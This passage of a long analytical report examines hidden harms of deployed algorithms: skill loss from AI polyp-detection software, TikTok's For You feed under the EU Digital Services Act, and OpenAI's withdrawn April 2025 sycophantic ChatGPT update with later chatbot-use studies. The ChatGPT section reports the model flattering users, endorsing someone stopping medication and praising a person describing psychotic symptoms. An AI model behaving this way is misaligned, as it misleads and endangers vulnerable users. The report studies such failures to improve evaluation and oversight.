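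*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, is closer to the Polish set-up because the hospital installed software in half of its examination rooms and the doctors worked both with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline from 2021 to 2023, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

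Henry and East noticed a more worrying difference in the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without software and 16 in an equally large group with it, so perhaps the boxes drew attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed. That is plausible, but only a randomised trial could confirm it.

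The strongest evidence for the software comes from clinics run by the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen facilities that received the software with 97 that had to wait. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the first group and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the second. Since the waiting facilities had not yet received the software, skill loss among their doctors is unlikely to have inflated this gain. The gain is about half that in the 44 pooled trials. This could be because skill loss inflated the trial results, but also because the VA doctors didn't use the software every time. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on unaided skill "remains undetermined".

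Trainees who use the software may never acquire the skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) quotes an editorial on the VA study that calls the software a possible crutch, which could hide a trainee's weakness until the software is removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports, by contrast, that doctors trained with the software later performed better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

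A loss of unaided skill would matter because the software can fail and some clinics don't have it. The software also misses some dangerous growths. At the VA, it did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that can lead to cancer. A doctor who relies on the software to mark polyps could miss these lesions even when it is running.

### What regulators collect after approval

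According to Budzyń and colleagues, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in a 2019 guideline, two years before the FDA approved GI Genius. The FDA's order for this type of device, printed in the Federal Register (2023), lists "user overreliance" as a risk. The term refers to errors that doctors make while using the device, and the order's remedies are a warning on the label and a test of whether doctors can use it safely. The order requires tests of detection, image quality, video delay and electrical safety, but no test of how doctors perform without the device after months of using it.

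Post-market monitoring in the US relies heavily on reports of individual events. A manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if the malfunction recurred. For polyp-detection software, the FDA does not let manufacturers combine malfunctions into summary reports.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. In addition, they must look for trends in less serious ones and actively gather evidence about how a device performs in use. (The EU AI Act has monitoring duties of its own.)

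Skill loss would be very unlikely to appear in the incident reports. A doctor might miss an adenoma while the software is off, and the patient would go home feeling well. If cancer appeared four years later, nobody would have a reason to blame a device that was not running and had not malfunctioned. The loss can be detected only by comparing hundreds of examinations. A European manufacturer could do this as part of its active monitoring, but it has little incentive to study how doctors perform without its product.

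Clinics and national registries are better placed to find a decline in unaided skill, because many already record what each doctor detects. They would also need to record whether the software was on. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the VA's data lacked this information. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of practice with it switched off. A clinic that uses the software for every patient has no unaided detection rate to monitor. The Polish researchers had one only because the software was repeatedly switched off for a trial with a different purpose.

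### A trial that could detect skill loss

A better trial could combine the VA's untouched comparison clinics with the Polish off days and the Norwegian removal phase.

1. Choose 60 clinics that have never used the software and record each doctor's detection rate for six months.
2. Give the software to half of them, chosen at random, and have the others wait two years.
3. At the clinics with the software, switch it off automatically on one randomly chosen day in five.
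4. Compare the off-day examinations with those at the waiting clinics in the same months. The gap estimates the skill loss. The on-day examinations, compared with the same clinics, give the software's real benefit.
5. Remove the software from some clinics at the end, to find out whether unaided detection recovers.

A change such as the suspension of a national screening programme would affect both groups of clinics, so it would be much less likely to be mistaken for skill loss. The trial should also record inspection times, advanced adenomas and serrated lesions.

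To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, researchers would need about 3,400 examinations in each group. Examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results, which could triple the number needed. VA clinics average roughly 1,500 colonoscopies a year, so 30 clinics of that size would perform about 45,000 a year, including about 9,000 off-day examinations.

Some patients would go without the software's help on days when it is switched off. This was easier to justify before the VA results, and it is a reason to keep those days few. But the benefit to patients is still uncertain, because no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

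If the Polish result is real, doctors' unaided performance fell within about three months, so a smaller study could have run before approval and might have caught the decline by including days without the software and a record of earlier performance. A slower decline would take years to show, as would the effect on a generation of trainees who never learned to search unaided. Clinics still waiting for the software are also becoming harder to find. The VA had 97 facilities without it when its study began and has since decided to buy it for all of them.

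## TikTok's video feed and the EU duty to assess systemic risk

The Polish researchers could measure a loss of skill only because a trial kept switching the doctors' software off. TikTok can switch off parts of its own software for millions of people at once, and it records what each of them watches, which gives it much better means of measuring a slow harm than any clinic or welfare office. Since 2023, EU law has also required the company to assess every year how its service might harm people. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not done this assessment properly.

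### How a feed narrows

TikTok's main screen is the For You feed, an endless series of videos that software picks for each user. The software learns from what the user does, such as liking a video or watching it for a long time. The European Commission complains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026) that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends.

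Viewing time is a proxy for what people want to see, much as cost was a proxy for medical need in the American hospital software. It fails in a similar way, because people also watch videos that upset them. EDRi's *TikTok's 'For You' feed risks pushing children and young people* summarises a 2023 Amnesty International study in which a student in Manila with bipolar disorder said that a single video can start a rabbit hole by catching his attention, even if he doesn't like it.

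An invented example shows how quickly a small difference in viewing time can change a feed. Sad videos make up 5% of what a teenager sees at first. She watches them for 15 seconds on average, and everything else for 10. At every update, the software multiplies each topic's share by her average viewing time and rescales the total to 100%. If *s* is the share of sad videos, the next share is 15*s* / (15*s* + 10(1 − *s*)). The last column shows the shares if she presses a "not interested" button right after the fifth update, which halves the weight of sad videos once.

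| Updates | Share of sad videos | Share if she presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 29% | 17% |
| 7 | 47% | 31% |
| 10 | 75% | 60% |
| 15 | 96% | 92% |

Two updates after she presses the button, the share is higher than when she pressed it, because the button changes the feed once while her viewing time changes it at every update. A real recommender is far more complicated and deliberately mixes in other material, so it probably wouldn't reach 96%. But the example has the same structure as the feedback loop in predictive policing, with attention in place of patrols.

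These videos can all follow the rules. A moderator who checks them one at a time might correctly approve every one, even if one girl sees fifty of them in an evening. Any harm would come from cumulative exposure and depend on who is watching and what she has already seen. Zanotti and colleagues' warning about recommender systems concerned the number of people exposed, but the number of exposures per person also matters here.

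### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 places extra duties on "very large" platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its Article 34, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, tells them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services. The article lists the risks in four groups:

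- illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- effects on elections, public debate and public security
- effects on gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Platforms have to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and how the design of their recommender systems influences it.

They must do this at least once a year, and also before they launch any function that is "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Only the assessment before a launch is strictly ex-ante. TikTok's feed had been running for years when the DSA took effect, so the company never had to assess it under that law before releasing it. Its yearly reports cover a system with an enormous record of use. If TikTok still can't estimate the size of a known harm in these reports, the reason isn't a lack of experience with the feed.

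Article 35 then requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Platforms must also consider how those measures affect fundamental rights. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that removing too much content counts as a risk itself. A video about sadness, for example, may comfort someone who has felt alone with depression and harm someone who has watched only such videos all evening, so banning it would be a crude answer.

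The duty to assess risk before launch had an early test in April 2024, when TikTok released a new app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins to tip creators (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). The Commission feared that the rewards could be addictive, especially for any children who got access. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment.

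TikTok did not provide a risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. The case ended after 105 days with TikTok's binding promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute.

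This was quick for a regulatory action, partly because an official can see within a day that a report doesn't exist. Regulators didn't have to prove that the rewards made anyone compulsive, and whether they did was never established. It is much harder to deal with a report that exists but measures the wrong thing.

### One rating for several harms

TikTok anticipated the harm in its 2025 risk report, if anticipating a harm means naming who would suffer and how. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the report treats what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content". TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video complies with the rules. It describes how this could happen separately for minors and adults.

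The rating is less specific. TikTok puts Concentrated Content into a category called "Online Engagement Risks", together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It gives the whole category one set of scores:

| Step | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Residual risk | Medium |

A single score can't show whether repetition poses more risk than a dangerous stunt, or more risk to a 14-year-old than to an adult. Isola also finds little in the report about what the feed serves after a first viewing, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they get more extreme. ECNL (2026), a European civil-society organisation, similarly complains that the section on fundamental rights again rates the residual risk as Medium, with no substantive information on how TikTok reached that rating.

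The fall from Medium-High to Medium depends on the safeguards. The main one against repetition is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on selected themes. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists mental health narratives and borderline extreme dieting among these themes. TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates. If it allowed one video in four on a theme, that would prevent long runs, but a user who watched 400 videos a day could still see 100 on that theme.

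TikTok supports the Medium rating with counts of the videos it removed. From the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, it took down 20,766 user-reported videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola objects that dispersion works on videos that TikTok permits, so removals don't show "whether a user is still served a fifth video" on a theme. This seems right, and it makes removals the wrong statistic for Concentrated Content. They have some bearing on the dangerous challenges in the same category, though even there a high number could mean either good moderation or a lot of bad videos.

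TikTok reports that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg point out that this figure doesn't show whether the tool works. People might use the filter because it helps or because they found no other tool that helped.

A more useful figure would be the share of teenagers for whom one sensitive theme fills more than half of a week's feed, measured with and without the dispersion safeguard. If the safeguard cut that share from 2% to 0.5%, for example, a regulator could argue about whether 0.5% was low enough. To calculate the figure, TikTok would need a log of what each user watched, labels for the themes, and a group of users without the safeguard, all of which it has had.

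### The users without the safeguard

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when viewed repeatedly. It did not say that it would withhold this protection from some users to study its effects. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) cites a confidential company document from 2023 on a control group of 10% of US users, about 15 million people at the time. The document describes the choice as a balance between safety and measuring the effect on daily active users and "core metrics".

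Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State, was in that group. The company's software assigned him to it at random in January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. TikTok's internal review reportedly found that he viewed 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day, according to a letter from Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal (U.S. Senate, 2026). The review reportedly also found that 73% of these videos contained themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that nearly 10% violated TikTok's own policies.

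By a rough calculation, at least 63% of the videos he viewed were on these themes and within the rules, even if every forbidden video was also a sad one. That is more than 4,700 videos in two weeks, or about 340 a day, and perfect moderation would have left them all in place. The forbidden videos were a malfunction, however, so the system did not work entirely as intended.

His death doesn't show that the safeguard would have saved him, because a single case has no comparison group and users with the protection may also have come to harm. But TikTok assigned the 15 million users at random, so any difference between them and the other 90% would be good evidence of what dispersion does, and far better evidence than anything in its EU report. The senators asked TikTok for these results, and asked whether it had assessed the risk to minors before the experiment began.

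They also called the experiment "depraved", although their letter accepts that testing for effectiveness is common practice. A control group is the right way to find out whether a safeguard works. The Polish clinics and the US Veterans Health Administration also had patients who went without the software. But it is hard to defend including minors without telling them or their parents, at least partly to learn how much a protection reduces use of the app. A medical trial would normally also have someone watching for serious harm, with the power to stop the trial. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest heavily in detection and enforcement.

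TikTok could feasibly have studied well-being. If it had surveyed 5,000 protected and 5,000 unprotected users who often watched sad videos, and 20% of the unprotected users had said the app made them feel worse, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over two percentage points between the groups. TikTok could have measured repetition without a survey.

Other documents from the American lawsuits suggest that TikTok measured its safety tools carefully but set a commercial limit on how much they could reduce use. Chapman and Steinberg quote an executive who would "accept a 5% drop in stay time" from screen-time features for groups such as minors and excessive users. One tool prompted users to stop after 60 minutes a day. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that in tests the tool lowered average use from around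 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. The company also tracked night-time use and found that 19% of its users aged 13 to 15 were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

Little of this internal data appears in TikTok's EU reports. Chapman and Steinberg caution that the documents mostly come from the plaintiffs' side, sometimes predate newer safety features and often cover only American users. They add that the lawsuits had not yet revealed much about the recommender system, although the account of the control group came out later that year. But the documents show that TikTok can produce such figures.

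### Test accounts and real users

Outsiders can't access TikTok's logs, so they have mostly studied the feed by pretending to be teenagers. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers registered three accounts in France as 13-year-olds. They scrolled for three to four hours, watched every post about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Within 15 to 20 minutes the feeds were mostly mental health content, according to Particle News' *Amnesty France files DSA complaint*, and after about 45 minutes two of the three accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. In Amnesty's 2023 tests, mental health content also filled more than half of the feed within 3 to 20 minutes.

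TikTok objected that this method predetermined the outcome. It has a point, since watching every sad video twice and nothing else gives the software a very clear signal about what to show. The manual tests therefore can't measure how often real teenagers end up in such a feed. They do show that nothing stopped the feed from reaching suicidal content on a 13-year-old's account, even though the accounts had sought out only sad videos. A safeguard should prevent that when the signals are strongest.

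Amnesty and its technical partners also ran automated accounts, which answer part of the objection:

1. They exported the viewing history of one of the manual accounts, with the time it had spent on each video.
2. They created new accounts and had them watch a set number of those videos for the same lengths of time. Different accounts received different proportions of sad videos, and baseline accounts watched only harmless ones.
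3. They waited 30 minutes for the software to update.
4. They collected at least 201 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, so that the measurement wouldn't change the feed.

The comparison with the baseline accounts separates the effect of viewing history from what TikTok shows everybody. The 12 automated accounts also received more mental health content, but the effect was weaker than on the manual accounts. One possible reason is that the automated accounts stopped reacting to videos before the researchers measured their feeds, while a real user's reactions keep shaping the feed. The stronger results on the manual accounts could also depend on unusually single-minded scrolling.

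Test accounts can't show whether these sequences of videos harm people. Amnesty interviewed three young people who had been through depression or self-harm, along with eight parents. One of the young people, Maëlle, joined TikTok in early 2021 to share funny videos with a friend after pupils at her school had bullied her. A sad song that touched her kept returning in her feed, which gradually filled with depressive videos. She describes the mechanism well, but she was struggling before she installed the app, so we can't infer from her story how she would have fared without it.

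Surveys have the same weakness on a larger scale. In a poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 that Amnesty commissioned in France, 58% said that disturbing content on social media affected them, for instance by making them sad or lowering their self-esteem. Of all those polled, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content, but only one in five reported succeeding. The poll asked about social media in general and relied on self-reports. The studies that Chapman and Steinberg cite link problematic use of social media with sadness, anxiety and poor body image. But unhappy teenagers may also use social media more, and a correlation would not show which caused the other.

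There is good evidence that the feed can produce such sequences, weak evidence on how common they are, and only suggestive evidence on how much damage they do. Outsiders would have great difficulty improving on this evidence. TikTok could use its own records to determine how common the sequences are, and it could run a properly supervised trial to study the damage.

### The Commission's preliminary findings

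The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and has published several sets of preliminary findings. None is a final decision.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, which concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' well-being and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission also considered the time limits too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding for parents. An official told reporters that several of TikTok's risk reports had serious shortcomings, according to the Irish broadcaster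 RTÉ.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The law firm Slaughter and May asked what the Commission has to prove before it can force a platform to redesign itself, and whether it had proved it. That is a fair question, because the law requires "effective" measures without specifying how much a measure must achieve.

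On 6 November 2026 the Commission found, again provisionally, that TikTok had neither adequately assessed nor effectively reduced the risk that its recommender leads users into rabbit holes. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Their examples included the "what I eat in a day" trend. The officials accepted that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments, but said it had failed to analyse them properly.

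The officials said that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the press release, which Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes at length, the cause is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users have asked not to see. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. In the invented example above, ignoring viewing time would remove the factor of 15 to 10 that makes the share grow, but it would not help a user who explicitly asks for sad videos.

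The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. This is sensible for enforcement, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the results, which TikTok disputes. The company said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. TikTok can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) discussed the case on 16 November, when TikTok had yet to respond formally.

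Dittmer, writing from the perspective of Amnesty's research, criticizes the DSA for relying on platforms to report their own risks and leaving regulators to prove that a report falls short, without clear standards for what it should contain. She wants binding rules on design, and would make companies prove with specific evidence that they comply. The Commission has moved in that direction with its proposed KIDS Act of September 2026, which would stop platforms from choosing what to show a child based on engagement alone. This provision would apply whether or not a platform had rated the risk correctly. According to Martin, officials said that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired it.

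## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and long-term chatbot use

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

The withdrawn version was an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports of its responses. In one, the chatbot endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. In another, a person wrote that they had stopped taking theirs and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot answered, "I’m proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

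### Four checks before launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update got through and describes four kinds of check.

| Check | What it measured | Why flattery passed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
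| Expert spot checks | Whether experienced staff who talked with the model found it helpful and respectful | Some felt it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user could get it to do harm, plus its answers on topics such as suicide and health | A person who enjoys being flattered is not attacking the model |
| Small user trials | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | The people who tried it liked it |

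(OpenAI also checks its most advanced models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as making bioweapons.)

The user trial was the only check that involved ordinary users, but it was badly suited to detecting this fault because OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up to judge the result. The trial was also not sensitive enough to detect rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that around 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and any whose delusions the model confirmed might well click thumbs-up.

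OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers felt uneasy. It released the update, and now calls this the wrong decision. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, considers it the biggest mistake in the affair. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), he objects that OpenAI trusted the results of automated tests and user trials over the judgment of people who had talked with the model.

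Testers' unease is easier to recognize as a warning in hindsight, because testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI does not report how often this happens. But the company had options besides launching the update or cancelling it. Georgetown Law points out that researchers had already published datasets for measuring sycophancy. Testing the update on one of them would probably have taken little time, and it could have given OpenAI a measurement to consider alongside the testers' vague unease.

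The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each chat. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could easily withdraw the update because it still had the old model, much as Amsterdam could easily stop Smart Check because it still had its caseworkers. The update's flattery was also crude, which made it easier to detect. According to Georgetown Law, AI experts warn that models may develop more skilful sycophancy, which would be harder to detect.

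### How the rewards favoured flattery

OpenAI first trains a chat model to imitate good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover different qualities, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights determine what the model learns.

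The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier chats and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

In an invented example of how this can happen, someone asks whether to quit a steady job to sell a doubtful product, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one. The table shows how much higher the candid answer scores.

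| Version of the training | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 3 points |
| With the thumbs signal only | 1 point |
| With a second change only | 1.5 points |
| With both changes | −0.5 points |

With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher. With both, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, and over many rounds of training a small lead can change how a model behaves. The combination helps explain where the flattery came from, but not why nobody caught it, because OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch.

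OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. It is therefore unclear how much of the flattery came from the reward signals and how much from the system message.

A thumbs-up is a proxy for good advice, as cost was a proxy for medical need in the American hospital software. People click it within seconds of reading an answer, long before they can tell whether the advice was good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

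### Was it a malfunction?

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and at the time it included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". The update malfunctioned by that standard, but by its reward signals and most of its test scores, it did what OpenAI had trained it to do. These measures were in effect a second specification, and OpenAI tested mainly against them rather than against the Model Spec.

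It makes more sense to treat the flattery as a malfunction, because the written rule existed and a test could have checked it. The April update is therefore weak evidence that assessors cannot foresee harm. The tendency was well known. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, another AI developer, of software that predicts which answers people will prefer. For common misconceptions, it often rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above an accurate one.

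*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had also noted that chatbots tend to echo what users believe at the expense of the facts. The paper is dated 25 March 2025, a month before the update, and four of its authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI says it had been researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

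### Personal advice and long conversations

OpenAI also wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A lonely person could come to have a model as their only confidant even if it never flattered anyone. This is a harder problem for an assessor than the flattery, because an assessment starts by describing a system and its purpose, and users changed the purpose after the launch.

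An assessor in 2024 could have anticipated some of this from similar products. People already used services such as Replika and Character.AI for companionship, and Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI. OpenAI had also prepared for personal conversations about self-harm. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with support.

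These safeguards worked best in short exchanges. In August 2025, OpenAI said that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

Long conversations would be riskier even without this degradation. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one in 1,000 messages from people in distress, however long they have been talking. A three-message test has a 0.3% chance of producing at least one dangerous reply, while a 300-message conversation has a 26% chance. If the safeguards also weaken as a conversation goes on, a short test underestimates the danger even more.

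OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of users wrote something that explicitly indicated possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in both groups. If these shares stayed the same, each group would include 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

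These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people have suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them will use ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could change the estimates a lot. To learn what the chatbot contributed, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

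Plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to serious harm. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs, cites a legal filing alleging that OpenAI's testing for this kind of behaviour in GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, was badly inadequate. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgement and says that a Californian court has combined a number of the cases into one proceeding. The allegations are unproven, but the proceedings may make internal documents public, as the American lawsuits against TikTok did.

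### A four-week trial

Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to have conversations about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

At the end of the study, the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. The table shows the results for three of these outcomes, adjusted for participants' starting levels.

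| Outcome | Slope for more time per day | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal compared with free topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

People who spent more time with the chatbot also socialised less (a slope of −0.05). The differences between the groups were small. The largest difference in loneliness was 0.04 points, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of loneliness scores at the start (0.77). Initial loneliness mattered far more. Someone who started one point lonelier than another participant ended about 0.88 points lonelier.

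The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is the most quoted result, but it is only a correlation, because nobody was assigned to heavy use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so initial loneliness doesn't explain the link. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, could have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

The comparisons between voice and text are better evidence because the assignment was random, but they control for time spent, which the assigned version affected. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 minutes with text. If a livelier voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, controlling for time removes the effect an assessor would want to find.

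Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how using ChatGPT affects people compared with not using it. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the researchers caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for less than 28. If about 0.15% of users become unusually attached to ChatGPT, as OpenAI later estimated, a sample of 981 would contain one or two of them.

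### Newer evidence on AI companions

Some later research includes the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

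This counts against the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive. But comparing final scores in two groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more, roughly 0.3 points on the loneliness scale in the MIT study. Adjusting for starting scores would help, but the comparison could still easily miss a small average effect, or a large effect on a few people.

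Studies of longer use are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced interaction with other people. This could be partly because some users were already withdrawing from others. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. It also reviews research finding that, over a longer period, people who turned to companions because they were lonely could become more disconnected from others, and so lonelier.

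If both findings are right, this is another feedback loop, and a short trial would tend to detect the relief but not the isolation. Nobody yet knows how common the loop is or how long it takes to develop.

### What developers test before release

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. Georgetown Law noted three months later that outsiders could not verify the fixes because the company had published only summaries of them. Since then, OpenAI's system cards, which report a model's safety tests, have given more detail.

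In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. The reliance test checks whether a model's replies encourage unhealthy attachment, for example at the expense of a user's relationships with people. An updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes a separate emotional reliance test for users under 18 and reports an improvement over the previous model.

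The tests have also become longer. In the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its test conversations are typically very long and include bad replies from older models, to see whether the new model continues in the same way. The earlier messages are fixed, so the user in the test can't react to what the new model writes. OpenAI has since added tests in which a simulated user does react. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, lists such a test for mental health. It also lists MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that the company developed it because most evaluations had concentrated on emergencies.

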